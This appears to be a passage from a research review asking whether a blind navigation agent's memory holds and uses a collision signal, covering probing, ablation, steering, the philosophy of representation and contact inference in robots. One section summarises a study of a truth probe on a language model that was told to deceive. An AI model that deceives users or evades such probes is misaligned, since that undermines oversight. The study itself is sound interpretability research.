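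*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows. Jiang trained small networks, including LSTMs, on tasks that require a running tally, such as tracking whether a string has so far contained an odd or even number of 1s. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's, so the information was still there. Yet on a task that required counting nested brackets, removing the direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third.

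Backup copies of the collision signal can explain why removing a neuron changes the agent's behaviour in some cases and not in others. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and the probe uses only the first. Removing that neuron disables the probe, but a newly trained probe can read the signal from the second. The agent's behaviour changes if its action layer relies on the first neuron, but not if it relies on the second. In both cases the memory still contains the information, so the experiment hasn't tested whether the agent needs it.

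This objection is stronger against a negative result than a positive one. If removing one direction made the agent ignore walls, and removing random directions didn't, that would show that the agent was using that direction, whether or not it had a backup, though it wouldn't show that the agent needed it.

The researchers fitted the blind agent's probe to standardised numbers, which creates another problem. Converting the probe's weights for use on the raw memory means dividing each weight by the standard deviation of the number it multiplies. Numbers that hardly vary can then dominate the direction, and removing it may change almost nothing. In one of Jiang's larger models, removing such a direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, although the model depended heavily on information about the tally. Removing the direction from the standardised numbers and then converting them back would avoid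 the problem.

To deal with backup copies, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeat the removal:

1. Fit a probe and remove its direction.
2. Fit a new probe to what remains, and remove its direction too.
3. Continue until a new probe does no better than always giving the most common answer.
4. Run the network without any of these directions and measure its behaviour.
5. Repeat the run with the same number of random directions removed.

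They applied this to BERT's final layer and measured how accurately the model still identified words. Its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property removed | Probe's accuracy beforehand | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
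| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the ends of phrases quite well, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties studied, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much the model's performance depended on the property.

Whether a property matters can also depend on the situation. In the experiment shown here, BERT could see the word it had to identify. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. Similarly, the blind agent might ignore the collision signal in open space but use it in a narrow corridor.

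Repeated removal can take out more information than researchers intend. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained the final prediction step. For the detailed parts of speech, accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%, which suggests that most of the drop came from losing part-of-speech information. Researchers could run a similar check on the blind agent by supplying the simulator's collision flag and retraining the action layer. They should also fit the successive probes only to forward steps, because probes fitted to all steps would also detect the last action, and the procedure would remove that information along with the collision signal.

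Jiang reached a different conclusion after replacing single removals with repeated ones. Removing one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9% on the odd-or-even task and a task that involved combining permutations. Repeated removal eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of network and task. Random removals of the same size eliminated no more than 4%.

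The LSTM results are the most relevant to the blind agent, but they are less clear. On the odd-or-even task, removing 100 of a layer's 128 dimensions along the probes' directions eliminated 96.5% of the LSTMs' accuracy above chance, while removing random dimensions did not reduce it. But a new probe could still tell odd from even after the removal with 86% accuracy, where chance is 50%. By Jiang's own standard, this leaves the test of whether the LSTMs need the information incomplete, though the contrast with random directions is good evidence that they use it. On the bracket task, removing 100 random dimensions reduced accuracy so much that Jiang also compared the effects of removing 32. The LSTMs then lost 57% with the probes' directions removed and 28% with random ones removed.

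### Features that move the probe but not the behaviour

The result of intervening on selected neurons depends on how researchers select them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. The model answered "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, to break the model's internal state down into 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at a time.

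The researchers ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. They then removed different sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| What the researchers removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's output | 17.6% |
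| 16 features that ranked high for both alignment and sensitivity | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's output about three times as much as the features that ranked high on both lists, but flipped only half as many of the model's answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a sign that it had stopped working.

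The paper's title suggests a broader conclusion than its results support. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the information the probe found did influence the model. Choosing features by alignment alone worked poorly. The features in the top row of the table were also chosen using the probe, but the choice took into account how active they were, and removing them had almost the same effect as removing the whole direction. The study covers one model, one layer and one kind of task.

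Wijmans and colleagues standardised the blind agent's memory before ranking its neurons by weight, so their ranking accounts for how much each neuron's activation varies. The ten neurons they chose should therefore be better candidates for an intervention than neurons chosen by raw alignment, but only an intervention could show whether the agent's moves depend on them.

### Writing a signal into memory

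Researchers can also add a signal and see whether it is enough to produce the expected behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* did this with its Sokoban agent, which is also recurrent. The agent's three memory layers follow the layout of the 8 × 8 board, with 32 cell values per layer for each square. One set of linear probes predicted whether the agent would step onto a given square again, and from which direction. Another predicted whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes that received only the board.

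The researchers then designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. Without interference, the agent took the short one. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

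| Memory layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses what the probes found. The agent still had to solve the puzzle after the changes, so they didn't merely disrupt it. In the examples the researchers examined, its decoded plan also switched to the long route. The random vectors also changed the agent's route surprisingly often. Their success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets, so using a single random vector as a control could have been very misleading.

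The blind agent would be harder to test this way. Its memory has no known layout, so researchers can't pick out the part that represents a particular place. The Sokoban probes also predicted the agent's own future moves, and writing a planned move into memory is fairly close to telling the agent what to do. A collision is a past event that the agent could respond to in several ways.

### A test for the blind agent

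To make a free step look like a collision, researchers could work with the standardised memory z and add a multiple of the probe's weights w:

z′ = z + c × w / |w|²

This raises the probe's total by c. If the total was typically −4 after free forward steps and +4 after collisions, setting c to 8 would raise the probe's estimated probability of a collision from 2% to 98%.

They would make the change after the LSTM updates its memory and before the action layer chooses a move. Only the part of the change to the top layer's 512 hidden values could affect the next move, so they should follow the agent for several steps. They should also fit a separate probe to those 512 values and repeat the test with that probe's direction. Because the agent's movements and sensors have no noise, they could save the simulation after a free step and continue it twice with the same random draws, once with the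 change and once without. Any difference in the agent's path would be due to the change.

The effects of editing the agent's memory can be compared with its behaviour after real collisions. It may not always turn away after a collision, because if it can slide along a wall, it can make sense to keep pressing forward. Suppose the agent turned after 60% of real collisions and 15% of free forward steps. If it uses the signal, writing a collision into memory after a free step should raise the 15% towards 60%, and removing the signal after a real collision should lower the 60% towards 15%. Edits along random directions should have little effect in either case. Together, these results would be strong evidence that the agent uses the signal to choose its moves.

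The random directions need to change the memory by a comparable amount, or they will seem harmless only because they change it less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, included such a control when they removed a direction linked to vision from language models. They also tested the models on tasks that the removal should not affect. In one model, Chameleon-7B, the removal lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on following routes described in words and raised it by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic. For the blind agent, the task that should not be affected could be travel through open space. If the agent also wandered off course there, the intervention probably damaged its navigation in general.

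Adding an artificial amount of signal could also push the memory into a state that never occurs naturally, and the agent might turn for that reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an alternative called activation patching. Researchers would record the memory after a real collision, take only the part that lies along the probe's directions, and use it to replace the same part of the memory after a free step. This keeps the signal at a realistic strength, though its combination with the rest of the memory may still be unusual.

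If writing a collision into the agent's memory had no effect, the agent might not use the signal, or other copies in its memory might still indicate a free step. Removing the signal repeatedly, until a new probe could no longer find it, would help distinguish between these explanations. If the agent then responded to walls exactly as before, it would not need any linearly readable collision signal, though it could still be using the information in a nonlinear form. Something like this may have happened in one of Jiang's runs with a type of network called Mamba. Removing 23 directions left a new probe with 51.4% accuracy on the odd-or-even task, where chance is 50%, yet the network solved the task as well as before.

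## Does the signal mean a collision or only a shortened step?

Habitat sets the collision flag when a forward step moves the agent less than commanded. In the blind agent's noise-free environment, only obstacles shorten steps, so a probe for collisions would get the same labels as a probe for shortened steps. Even perfect accuracy therefore can't show which of the two the agent's memory represents.

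The philosopher Fred Dretske described the general form of this problem in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). He argued that when a law ties two properties together in the right way, no signal can carry information about one without carrying information about the other. In the simulator, a few lines of code tie collisions to shortened steps as such a law would. On a real floor the tie is looser, because a robot's wheels can also slip and shorten a step when nothing is in the way.

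At least four readings of the signal fit the data:

- Contact: an obstacle was in the way of the last step.
- Shortened step: the last forward step covered less than 0.25 metres, for whatever reason.
- Mismatch: the last movement differed from what the agent's action normally produces, in any way and after any action.
- Summary: the memory records the last action together with the movement that followed, and the probe finds the blocked steps within this record.

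The four t-SNE clusters fit the summary reading best, but more than one reading can be true. Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that the same pattern of activity can carry information about several properties, so a summary could include a signal for shortened steps.

A problem specific to the contact reading is that an invisible brake on open floor could stop the agent exactly where a wall would have. The network would receive the same inputs in both cases, so its memory would end up in the same state. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) proves a similar point about decoders for language models. If two matched worlds have different correct answers, a decoder that receives only what is identical in both must give the same answer in both, so it can't be right more than half the time. Likewise, at the moment of stopping, no probe could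 tell walls from matching brakes with better than 50% accuracy.

A contact signal could therefore differ from a shortened-step signal only if it used earlier experience, such as having just walked across the same spot. The experiments that follow should take place on floor the agent has recently crossed, which should be easy to find because the agent often doubles back.

### Experiments that separate the readings

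Wijmans and colleagues ran none of these experiments, but each needs only a small change to the simulator or to the agent's inputs. The original probe should stay fixed, because refitting it with new labels would train it to make a new distinction. The table shows whether the probe would be expected to classify each case as a collision under three of the readings. The score is a − f / 0.25, the shortfall in forward movement as a fraction of a full step.

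| What happens on clear floor | Score | Contact | Shortened step | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The floor slips and a forward step covers 0.15 m | 0.4 | no | yes | yes |
| The floor slips and a forward step covers 0.35 m | −0.4 | no | no | yes |
| An invisible brake stops a forward step | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| The agent moves freely, but its position reading stays the same | 1 | no | yes | yes |
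| On the next free step, the position reading is correct again | −1 | no | no | yes |
| A turn jams and the heading doesn't change | 0 | no | no | yes |

The false position reading is useful both when it begins and when it ends. It first makes a free step look blocked. When the reading returns to normal, the agent seems to jump 0.5 metres in one step, which is a mismatch but not a shortened step.

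Changing the step length would show what the network compares its movement with. If every free step covered 0.20 metres, each would score 0.2, the same as a slide along a wall at about 27 degrees. A signal tied to the original 0.25 metres would indicate a collision at every step. If the network can learn a new step length during an episode, the false alarms would fade. With free steps of 0.30 metres, a collision that shortened a step to 0.26 metres would set the simulator's flag, but a signal tied to 0.25 metres would miss it.

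The summary reading and the shortened-step reading predict much the same results for the original probe, but they differ on what else the ten neurons should encode. If the summary reading is right, a new probe on those neurons should be able to detect, after a jammed turn, that the agent tried to turn, and perhaps that the turn failed. If the neurons tracked only shortened steps, their activity would be the same after a jammed turn as after a completed turn or a free forward step.

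The agent's behavior could also help, provided that it uses the signal:

- If the signal means contact, the agent should keep going after a slip on floor it knows to be clear.
- If it means a shortened step, the agent should treat the slip like a wall, perhaps by turning away or trying to follow a wall that isn't there.
- If it means a mismatch, the agent should react in a similar way when a step goes too far or a turn jams.
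- If it is a summary, the agent could respond to each case differently, for example by repeating a jammed turn but going around a blocked spot.

The agent never experienced slips or jammed turns in training, so odd behaviour might only show that unfamiliar inputs disrupt it. As a control, researchers could introduce an equally unfamiliar change unrelated to movement, such as a brief error in the reported location of the goal.

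The tests might also give no consistent answer. Nothing in training rewarded the network for telling an obstacle from some other cause of a short step. Harding allows that when two properties occur together in training, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them a network represents. Training a new agent among both walls and slippery patches would reward it for telling the two apart, because continuing forward works on a slippery patch but fails at a wall.

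### What "sensor" adds to "correlates"

Even clear results would show only what triggers the signal, and a trigger is not always part of a signal's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a blow to the head that triggers a thinker's internal symbol for dogs. The symbol still means "dog", not "dog or blow to the head". Similarly, if a slip triggers the collision signal, the signal might mean "shortened step" and be correct, or mean "obstacle" and be a false alarm.

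Philosophers have proposed several conditions that an internal state must meet before it counts as representing something. The least demanding is that it carries information, though Dretske's version of this condition is strict. A signal carries the information that there was a collision only if

P(collision | signal) = 1

and the probability would have been lower without the signal. Dretske argued for a probability of exactly 1 with a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Someone who draws a ball without looking doesn't know that it is red, even though it probably is. By this standard, the probe's "collision" answers don't carry the information that there was a collision if any of them are false alarms. The memory itself might still meet the standard, because the simulator has no noise and some of the errors may be the probe's own.

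Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses the weaker notion of a correlation that the system can exploit. For Harding, a pattern of activity carries information about a property if a probe can predict the property well on new examples. The blind agent's memory almost certainly meets both weaker conditions. But carrying information doesn't determine what the signal means, because in the simulator any signal that carries information about obstacles also carries information about shortened steps.

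A second condition is that the system uses the information. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, imagined covering a hole in a wall with a picture of a black horse. A picture of a white cow would have worked as well, because what the picture depicts doesn't affect whether it covers the hole. A collision signal could likewise affect the agent for reasons unrelated to what it indicates, for example if large values in those neurons disturbed the network.

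Harding's test for use rules out such cases with two requirements. Removing the information must make performance worse "in an expected way", and probes for other properties must give nearly the same answers as before. For the blind agent, the expected change might be more repeated pushes against the same obstacle, while probes could still read its position, heading and last action just as well. If the agent began stopping short of its goals instead, the removal would probably have damaged something else. Nobody has reported an intervention on the blind agent's collision signal, so whether the signal passes this test is unknown.

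Evidence about how the agent uses the signal could also help decide between "obstacle" and "shortened step". Shea describes representations as internal states that have exploitable relations to the world and take part in processes that serve some task. On his account, what a state represents depends on which of its correlations helps explain the system's success. If the blind agent responds to the signal by taking a detour, the detour works because an obstacle is there and would block the next attempt too. The lost distance alone would be no reason to take a detour. This is a good argument for "obstacle", but only if the agent does use the signal this way.

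Some philosophers would not accept that how the agent uses the signal determines whether it means a collision or only a shortened step. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses a similar dispute about neurons that a dragonfly uses to catch mosquitoes. One can say that these neurons represent a mosquito, but other descriptions also fit the cases in which they help the dragonfly to eat.

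The third condition is that the signal can be wrong. A sensor meets this condition because it has a function and can fail to perform it. Carrying information in Dretske's sense isn't enough, since a signal carries the information that there was a collision only if there was one. Dretske identified the content of a learned state with the kind of information it developed to carry. The untrained control is therefore relevant to whether the signal is a sensor, as well as to whether it was learned. If random weights already supplied the signal, it did not develop to indicate collisions, though training might still have given it a use.

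Harding proposes testing for error by correcting the internal state and checking whether performance improves. Researchers could give the agent a false position reading on open floor and wait for it to turn away from a wall that isn't there. They would then repeat the step, but overwrite the signal with its value for a free step. If the agent now went straight, the signal had been wrong and had caused the turn. This test would also separate the network's errors from the probe's, because correcting the internal state would not improve performance if only the probe was wrong.

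*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. The loss of generality matters little here because the blind agent has only one task. Whether the signal can be wrong is worth testing even if the definition doesn't require it, since such errors could explain why the agent sometimes takes a bad route.

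### Is a reliable indicator enough?

An engineer might find these conditions excessive. A bumper switch on a robot is a collision sensor even if no program ever reads it. Dretske's own 1984 definition covers any system whose function is to indicate the state of something, including a doorbell and a car's tachometer. *Representation Re-construed*, by Akagi, describes a still looser usage, which it calls the "receptor notion", following the philosopher William Ramsey. In this usage, a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it, so even the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap would count as a representation. An internal state that reliably follows collisions would easily qualify.

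Ramsey thinks this usage is too generous. As the philosopher Mark Sprevak explains, Ramsey holds that many states scientists call representations could be redescribed as causal relays with little loss to the science. If the blind agent doesn't use its collision signal, the signal isn't even a relay, because it doesn't affect the agent's behaviour.

The comparison with a bumper switch is also incomplete, because an engineer installed the switch to detect collisions. A signal in a trained network can get such a purpose only from the network's training or from how the signal is used. Without either, "the agent has learned a collision sensor" means only that a linear probe can decode collisions from the agent's memory.

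Using "sensor" in the looser sense is harmless in a claim about what the memory contains. But Wijmans and colleagues' explanation for the agent's wall-following requires the stronger sense, because it works only if the agent responds to the signal.

### Detection, prediction, memory and maps

A collision sensor in either sense reports on the present. Three other abilities are easy to confuse with it, but researchers could test them separately by giving the probe different questions about the memory after a given step:

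| Ability | Question |
|---|---|
| Detection | Did the last step hit something? |
| Prediction | Would a forward step now hit something? |
| Memory | Did the agent hit something 50 steps ago? |
| Map | Is there an obstacle 1 metre to the left? |

The 2023 collision probe tested only detection. A test of prediction would have to leave out repeated pushes at the same spot. Even then, as Sion notes about language models, decoding a future event from a network doesn't show that the network computes the consequences of its actions or uses them to choose what to do.

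Wijmans and colleagues used small multi-layer networks to decode the agent's past and future positions from its memory. The average error for its position 100 steps earlier was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given the memory from a different journey. The decoders also beat this baseline for positions 10 steps ahead, but not for the more distant future, where they did not predict the agent doubling back. The researchers point out that an agent trying to arrive quickly would not take a route if it could predict having to turn round.

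The decoders were also less accurate at recovering past positions on excursions, which the researchers interpret as the agent forgetting its detours. The agent could therefore detect every collision on a detour but remember few of them. Testing this would require a probe for past collisions, since the position results don't show what the agent remembers about walls.

A map shows more than a list of collisions. When the agent had walked close to one wall, the map decoder often drew a second, parallel wall, as in a corridor, although the decoder must have relied partly on what it had learned about houses. Shea treats maps separately from simple correlations because a map works by having relations between its parts that match relations between places. A yes-or-no collision signal has no such structure.

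A record of the agent's positions gives a partial map without any collision signal, because everywhere the agent has walked must be free floor. To test whether collisions add to the map, researchers could replay the inputs from a recorded journey through the network, erase the collision signal after every step, and decode the map at the end. If the decoded walls became less accurate while the agent's past positions could still be decoded as well as before, the agent was using collisions to build the map.

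## Do other agents infer contact that they cannot sense?

Before the blind-agent study, researchers had decoded contacts from a walking robot's network, though the robot could not sense them. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that took the four-legged robot ANYmal through mud, snow and thick vegetation without cameras or touch sensors. The controller's only inputs were its commands and the previous two seconds of signals from the robot's own body, such as joint angles and tilt.

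After training, the researchers froze the controller and trained a second network, a decoder, on the output of one of the controller's internal layers. The decoder was trained to estimate things that only the simulator recorded: which feet were touching something, the shape of the ground around them, its friction, and any outside force on the body. When the left front foot hit a step, the decoder's estimate of the height of the ground ahead rose and became less certain. The decoder also estimated that the surface against the foot was vertical, which identified the collision as frontal. On a wet whiteboard, its friction estimate fell as soon as a foot slipped. The estimate rose again about two seconds after the robot had left the board, matching the two seconds of history in the controller's input.

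Lee and colleagues called this "a strong indicator" that the controller represents its environment internally "and uses it for decision making". Decoding can't show that the controller uses the representation. The evidence that the representation exists is also weaker than the 2023 probe's, because the decoder had a hidden layer and received the robot's current measurements, so it could have computed some of the answers itself. The results are snapshots of single runs, with no accuracy score and no untrained control.

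A separate analysis gives better evidence that the agent uses information from the collision. The researchers calculated how much a small change in each past measurement would change the commanded height of a foot. More than a second after the foot hit the step, the command was still sensitive to the joint readings from the moment of impact. So the collision affected later commands, though perhaps not through the information that the decoder recovered.

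The robot's blind controller also had help from a teacher network in learning about contact. The researchers first trained the teacher, which received the simulator's contact and terrain data, then trained the controller to copy both the teacher's actions and its internal summary of those data. A blind controller trained on reward alone, with a shorter input history, failed to learn to walk.

### Contact as a gap between command and movement

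These robots can infer contact in much the same way as the blind agent, by comparing a command with the movement that followed. Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Dexterity*, explain how this works in a humanoid robot whose motors behave like springs. If the robot commands a joint to one angle and measures another, then

gap = commanded angle − measured angle

motor torque ≈ K × gap − D × joint speed

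where K and D are fixed settings of the motor. An obstacle that holds the joint back widens the gap. The network can calculate the gap only if it receives its own previous command, as the blind agent does.

In one task the robot had to find a football by feel and trap it under its foot. The ball could be anywhere in an area of 30 by 40 centimetres, and the robot succeeded in 92.9% of simulated attempts. The researchers also trained separate networks to estimate the ball's position from the robot's recent inputs, with an average error of 9.5 centimetres. This shows that the inputs contain information about contact. It doesn't show that the controller represents that information, because the separate networks didn't use the controller's internal layers.

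*ContactMimic* (2026) applies a linear probe to both the inputs and the internal layers of a humanoid robot's controller. The 2023 study lacks this comparison with the raw inputs. The humanoid had learned to make or avoid contact on command, with rewards that depended on contact, so contact was part of its task in a way that it was not for the blind agent.

The closest match in network type is an LSTM that controls a humanoid climbing stairs. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze this network and fitted linear probes to three successive layers. A probe on the last layer before the action output explained 66% of the variation in the slope of the ground ahead. A signal so close to the output is well placed to affect the next move, whereas the 2023 probe drew on the whole memory.

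Pan and colleagues also tracked the network's terrain estimate through a first collision with a stair, where the true slope was about 0.3 radians. The estimate was 0.175 at impact, rose to more than 0.5 within half a second, and approached the true value about a second after impact. On a real body, one collision may only begin an inference that takes several contacts. But here too, the network had this information because it was trained to reconstruct the terrain as well as to earn reward. A version trained on reward alone walked less well.

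### A robot that remembers a blocked route

Feng and colleagues changed an internal contact signal in a blind four-legged robot called Lite3 to see whether the robot would behave differently. None of the previous four studies did this.

The robot had to navigate mazes with corridors about 0.9 metres wide. It first walked into a branch that ended at a wall, then had to back out, return to the junction and choose again. Recovering from a collision is not enough for this, because a robot can turn away from a wall and then walk back to it.

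The controller works in stages:

1. Fifty times a second, a recurrent network receives 62 numbers about the body, including joint angles, motor torques and acceleration. It doesn't receive the goal.
2. The network condenses what it has received so far into 32 numbers, the contact memory.
3. A second network receives the contact memory, together with 12 numbers about the current situation and the target, and chooses how fast to walk and turn.
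4. A fixed controller converts these speeds into leg movements.

An earlier collision can influence the choice of route only through the contact memory. This memory is therefore much easier to test than the blind agent's, where researchers would first have to separate information about collisions from everything else. Researchers can also replace the contact memory's 32 numbers without affecting the robot's balance or gait.

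### Two histories, one present

To test whether the robot uses its contact memory, Feng and colleagues set up pairs of episodes in which the robot reached the same junction. Its position, speed, target and current observations matched within set tolerances. The only relevant difference was which branch the robot had earlier found blocked. They then left the contact memory alone, cleared it, or replaced it with the one from the other episode in the pair. Each result comes from 100 pairs.

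| Contact memory at the junction | Choice fitted the history in memory | Entered the blocked branch | Succeeded in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Cleared | 49% (fitted its real history) | 51% | 100% |
| Swapped | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The robot turned in opposite directions after the two histories, at about 0.9 radians per second, when its memory was left unchanged. Once the memory was cleared, it turned the same way after both histories, at about half that speed. The blocked branch was on each side equally often, so always turning that way was right about half the time.

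After the swap, the robot avoided the open branch and walked into the blocked one every time. That specific mistake makes it unlikely that clearing the memory just confused the robot in some general way. In the 60% of cases where the robot still succeeded, the new collision corrected its contact memory and it found its way out.

This is much stronger evidence that the robot uses the information than a probe's accuracy is. But a swap replaces all 32 numbers, which could also record where the robot has walked. Feng and colleagues therefore trained one version to remember only the walls it had touched and another to remember only a trace of its path, with marks where it had collided. In the matched test, the version that remembered walls chose correctly 72% of the time and the other 49%. Most of the useful information came from the walls, but the robot needed to remember both the walls and its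 path to choose correctly every time.

### How long the memory lasts

The researchers also lengthened the interval between the collision and the choice. The robot still chose correctly 70% of the time after 20 seconds, 65% after walking 12 metres, and 80% after six turns. Its choices fell to chance at 30 seconds, 16 metres or ten turns. Twenty seconds is 1,000 control steps, so the contact memory can retain a collision for many steps, whereas the 2023 probe tested only for a collision on the last step.

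In another experiment, the researchers compared robots that retained different amounts of their past. Some of the mazes had a multi-step dead end, which lengthened the detour between the collision and the choice.

| What the robot retains | Chose the open branch | Escaped a multi-step dead end | Re-entered the blocked branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 0% | 7% |
| Last half-second, to react to collisions | 5% | 0% | 14% |
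| A short window of its past | 86% | 20% | 56% |
| Ordinary recurrent memory | 93% | 57% | 28% |
| 32-number contact memory | 100% | 95% | 3% |

The first two robots rarely re-entered the blocked branch only because they rarely got as far as a second choice.

The comparison between 95% and 57% is fair in most respects, since both robots had recurrent networks of the same size and the same training budget. But the ordinary network passed its whole recurrent state to the part that chose the route, and it had no training target for what that state should contain. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of the other network's narrow channel from the benefit of its training target.

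Feng and colleagues describe the ordinary network as having the same class of memory as the blind agent. But the network learned by copying a teacher's actions, while the blind agent learned from reward, so the network's 57% is a poor guide to how the blind agent would do in such a maze.

The advantage held on the physical robot, which had no contact detector. Over 30 trials, the robot with the contact memory succeeded in 87%, the one with ordinary recurrent memory in 33%, and the one that only reacted to collisions in 7%. The remaining failures came mainly from drift in the robot's estimate of its position, which led it to apply the correct branch from memory in the wrong place.

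### What the teacher supplied

The blind robot learned its contact memory by copying a teacher, not from reward. Feng and colleagues first trained the teacher with a map that showed only the walls it had touched. A wall appeared on the map when the simulator registered a force of at least 5 newtons and the robot was within 8 centimetres of the wall. The teacher compressed this map into 32 numbers, and the researchers then trained the blind robot to reproduce those numbers from its body signals.

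The robot therefore had a target for its contact memory at every step, which helps explain how it learned to remember a collision for 20 seconds even though its training passed error signals back through only 64 steps, or 1.3 seconds. An agent trained on reward alone has no such target. The experiment is a good model for testing whether an agent uses a contact signal, but it is not evidence that reward alone would produce one.

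The blind agent in the 2023 study, by contrast, was trained without contact labels, but the study did not test whether the agent uses information about contact. Feng and colleagues wrongly describe this agent as trained on collision signals. The error matters because the absence of contact labels is the 2023 study's strength, whereas the training of Feng and colleagues' own robot depended on records of collisions.

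A better-informed teacher does not necessarily produce a better student. When Feng and colleagues gave the teacher the full map, it succeeded in every maze, but its student chose the open branch only 81% of the time. The teacher's choices now depended partly on walls that the student had never touched and so had no information about.

Bhatt and colleagues found a similar problem with the football. A blind robot that copied a teacher with access to the ball's position trapped the ball in only 31% of attempts, although this rate varied widely between training runs. The 92.9% figure came from a robot that learned by trial and error. This is some evidence that reward can teach a network to use contact, but part of that reward was for touching the ball.

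Random pushes during training are a common way to make robots steadier, but Feng and colleagues also switched these off, because the robot can't tell a push from contact with a wall by its body signals. The contact memory is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the blind agent's signal, which might mean "obstacle" or only "shortened step". If someone shoved the robot in an open corridor, it might later avoid that corridor as if it were blocked.

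### Agents that keep pushing

Some navigation agents don't make good use of their collisions. Pham and colleagues tested which signals could predict a collision within an agent's next three actions, with blocking on. They scored each signal by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen moment before a collision gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen safe moment. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

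| Signal | AUROC, all moments | AUROC where the agent had not been stuck before |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own outputs | 0.301–0.673 | 0.478–0.645 |
| Clearance measured from depth images | 0.759–0.832 | 0.714–0.851 |
| Movement history | 0.862–0.981 | cannot warn |

The ranges cover the agents tested on the main set of routes. The outputs included how evenly an agent spread its preference over its options and how likely it was to stop. Reversing a signal that scores 0.301 would give 0.699, so a low score can still be informative, but the direction and strength of the relationship varied from agent to agent. Movement history, the paper's rule based on earlier failed steps, does well because an agent that gets stuck tends to try the same step again.

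CMA, one of the agents with a recurrent memory, averaged 300 collision steps per episode, in fewer than four unbroken runs of about 80 steps each. Its camera view would barely have changed during each run, so its inputs contained evidence that it was stuck. Either its network did not detect this, or it did but the agent's behavior did not change. The agent may have learned with sliding on, where pushing forward against a wall often works.

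Pham and colleagues did not test the agents' hidden states, which they note might still encode the risk of a collision. Poor warnings from an agent's outputs therefore don't show that its memory lacks a collision signal. If a probe found clear collision information in CMA's memory, CMA would be a good example of an agent that has this information but fails to act on it.

### Why reward might favour a record of collisions

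We have a theoretical reason to expect reward to produce some record of collisions, even without a teacher. An agent that can't observe its whole situation can act optimally by using its belief, meaning the probability of each possible state of the world given everything the agent has observed and done. If it keeps this belief up to date, it doesn't need to remember the observations.

A failed step changes the belief through Bayes' rule:

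P(wall | no movement) = P(no movement | wall) × P(wall) / P(no movement)

Suppose a robot gives a 20% chance to a wall being directly ahead, and its wheels slip completely on 5% of steps. If it tries to go forward and doesn't move, the probability of a wall rises to

1 × 0.2 / (1 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83

After a second failure it is 0.99. In the blind agent's world, which has no slipping, a single failure would make it 1.

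In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested whether networks trained on reward learn to store such beliefs. In one task, an agent is told at the start of a long corridor which way to turn at the far end. They calculated the correct belief at every step and estimated how many bits of information the network's hidden state carried about it. In a corridor of length 50, a complete record of the belief would take about 6.7 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5, and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

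They then added variables that changed at random and were irrelevant to the task. During training, the network gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones. This suggests that reward favours useful information, though it didn't remove the rest. With four irrelevant variables, the network still held more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was more to know about them.

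These results make it more plausible that training gave the blind agent its collision signal, but the 2022 study trained a different kind of agent. Its networks learned to estimate the future reward of each action, and the agent took the action with the highest estimate, so information that improved the estimates could directly improve its choices. The blind agent does not use its reward estimate to choose a move. Lambrechts and colleagues left agents of this kind to future work, though they expected similar results. The LSTM was also among their weaker networks, earning less reward and encoding less information about the belief in several tasks.

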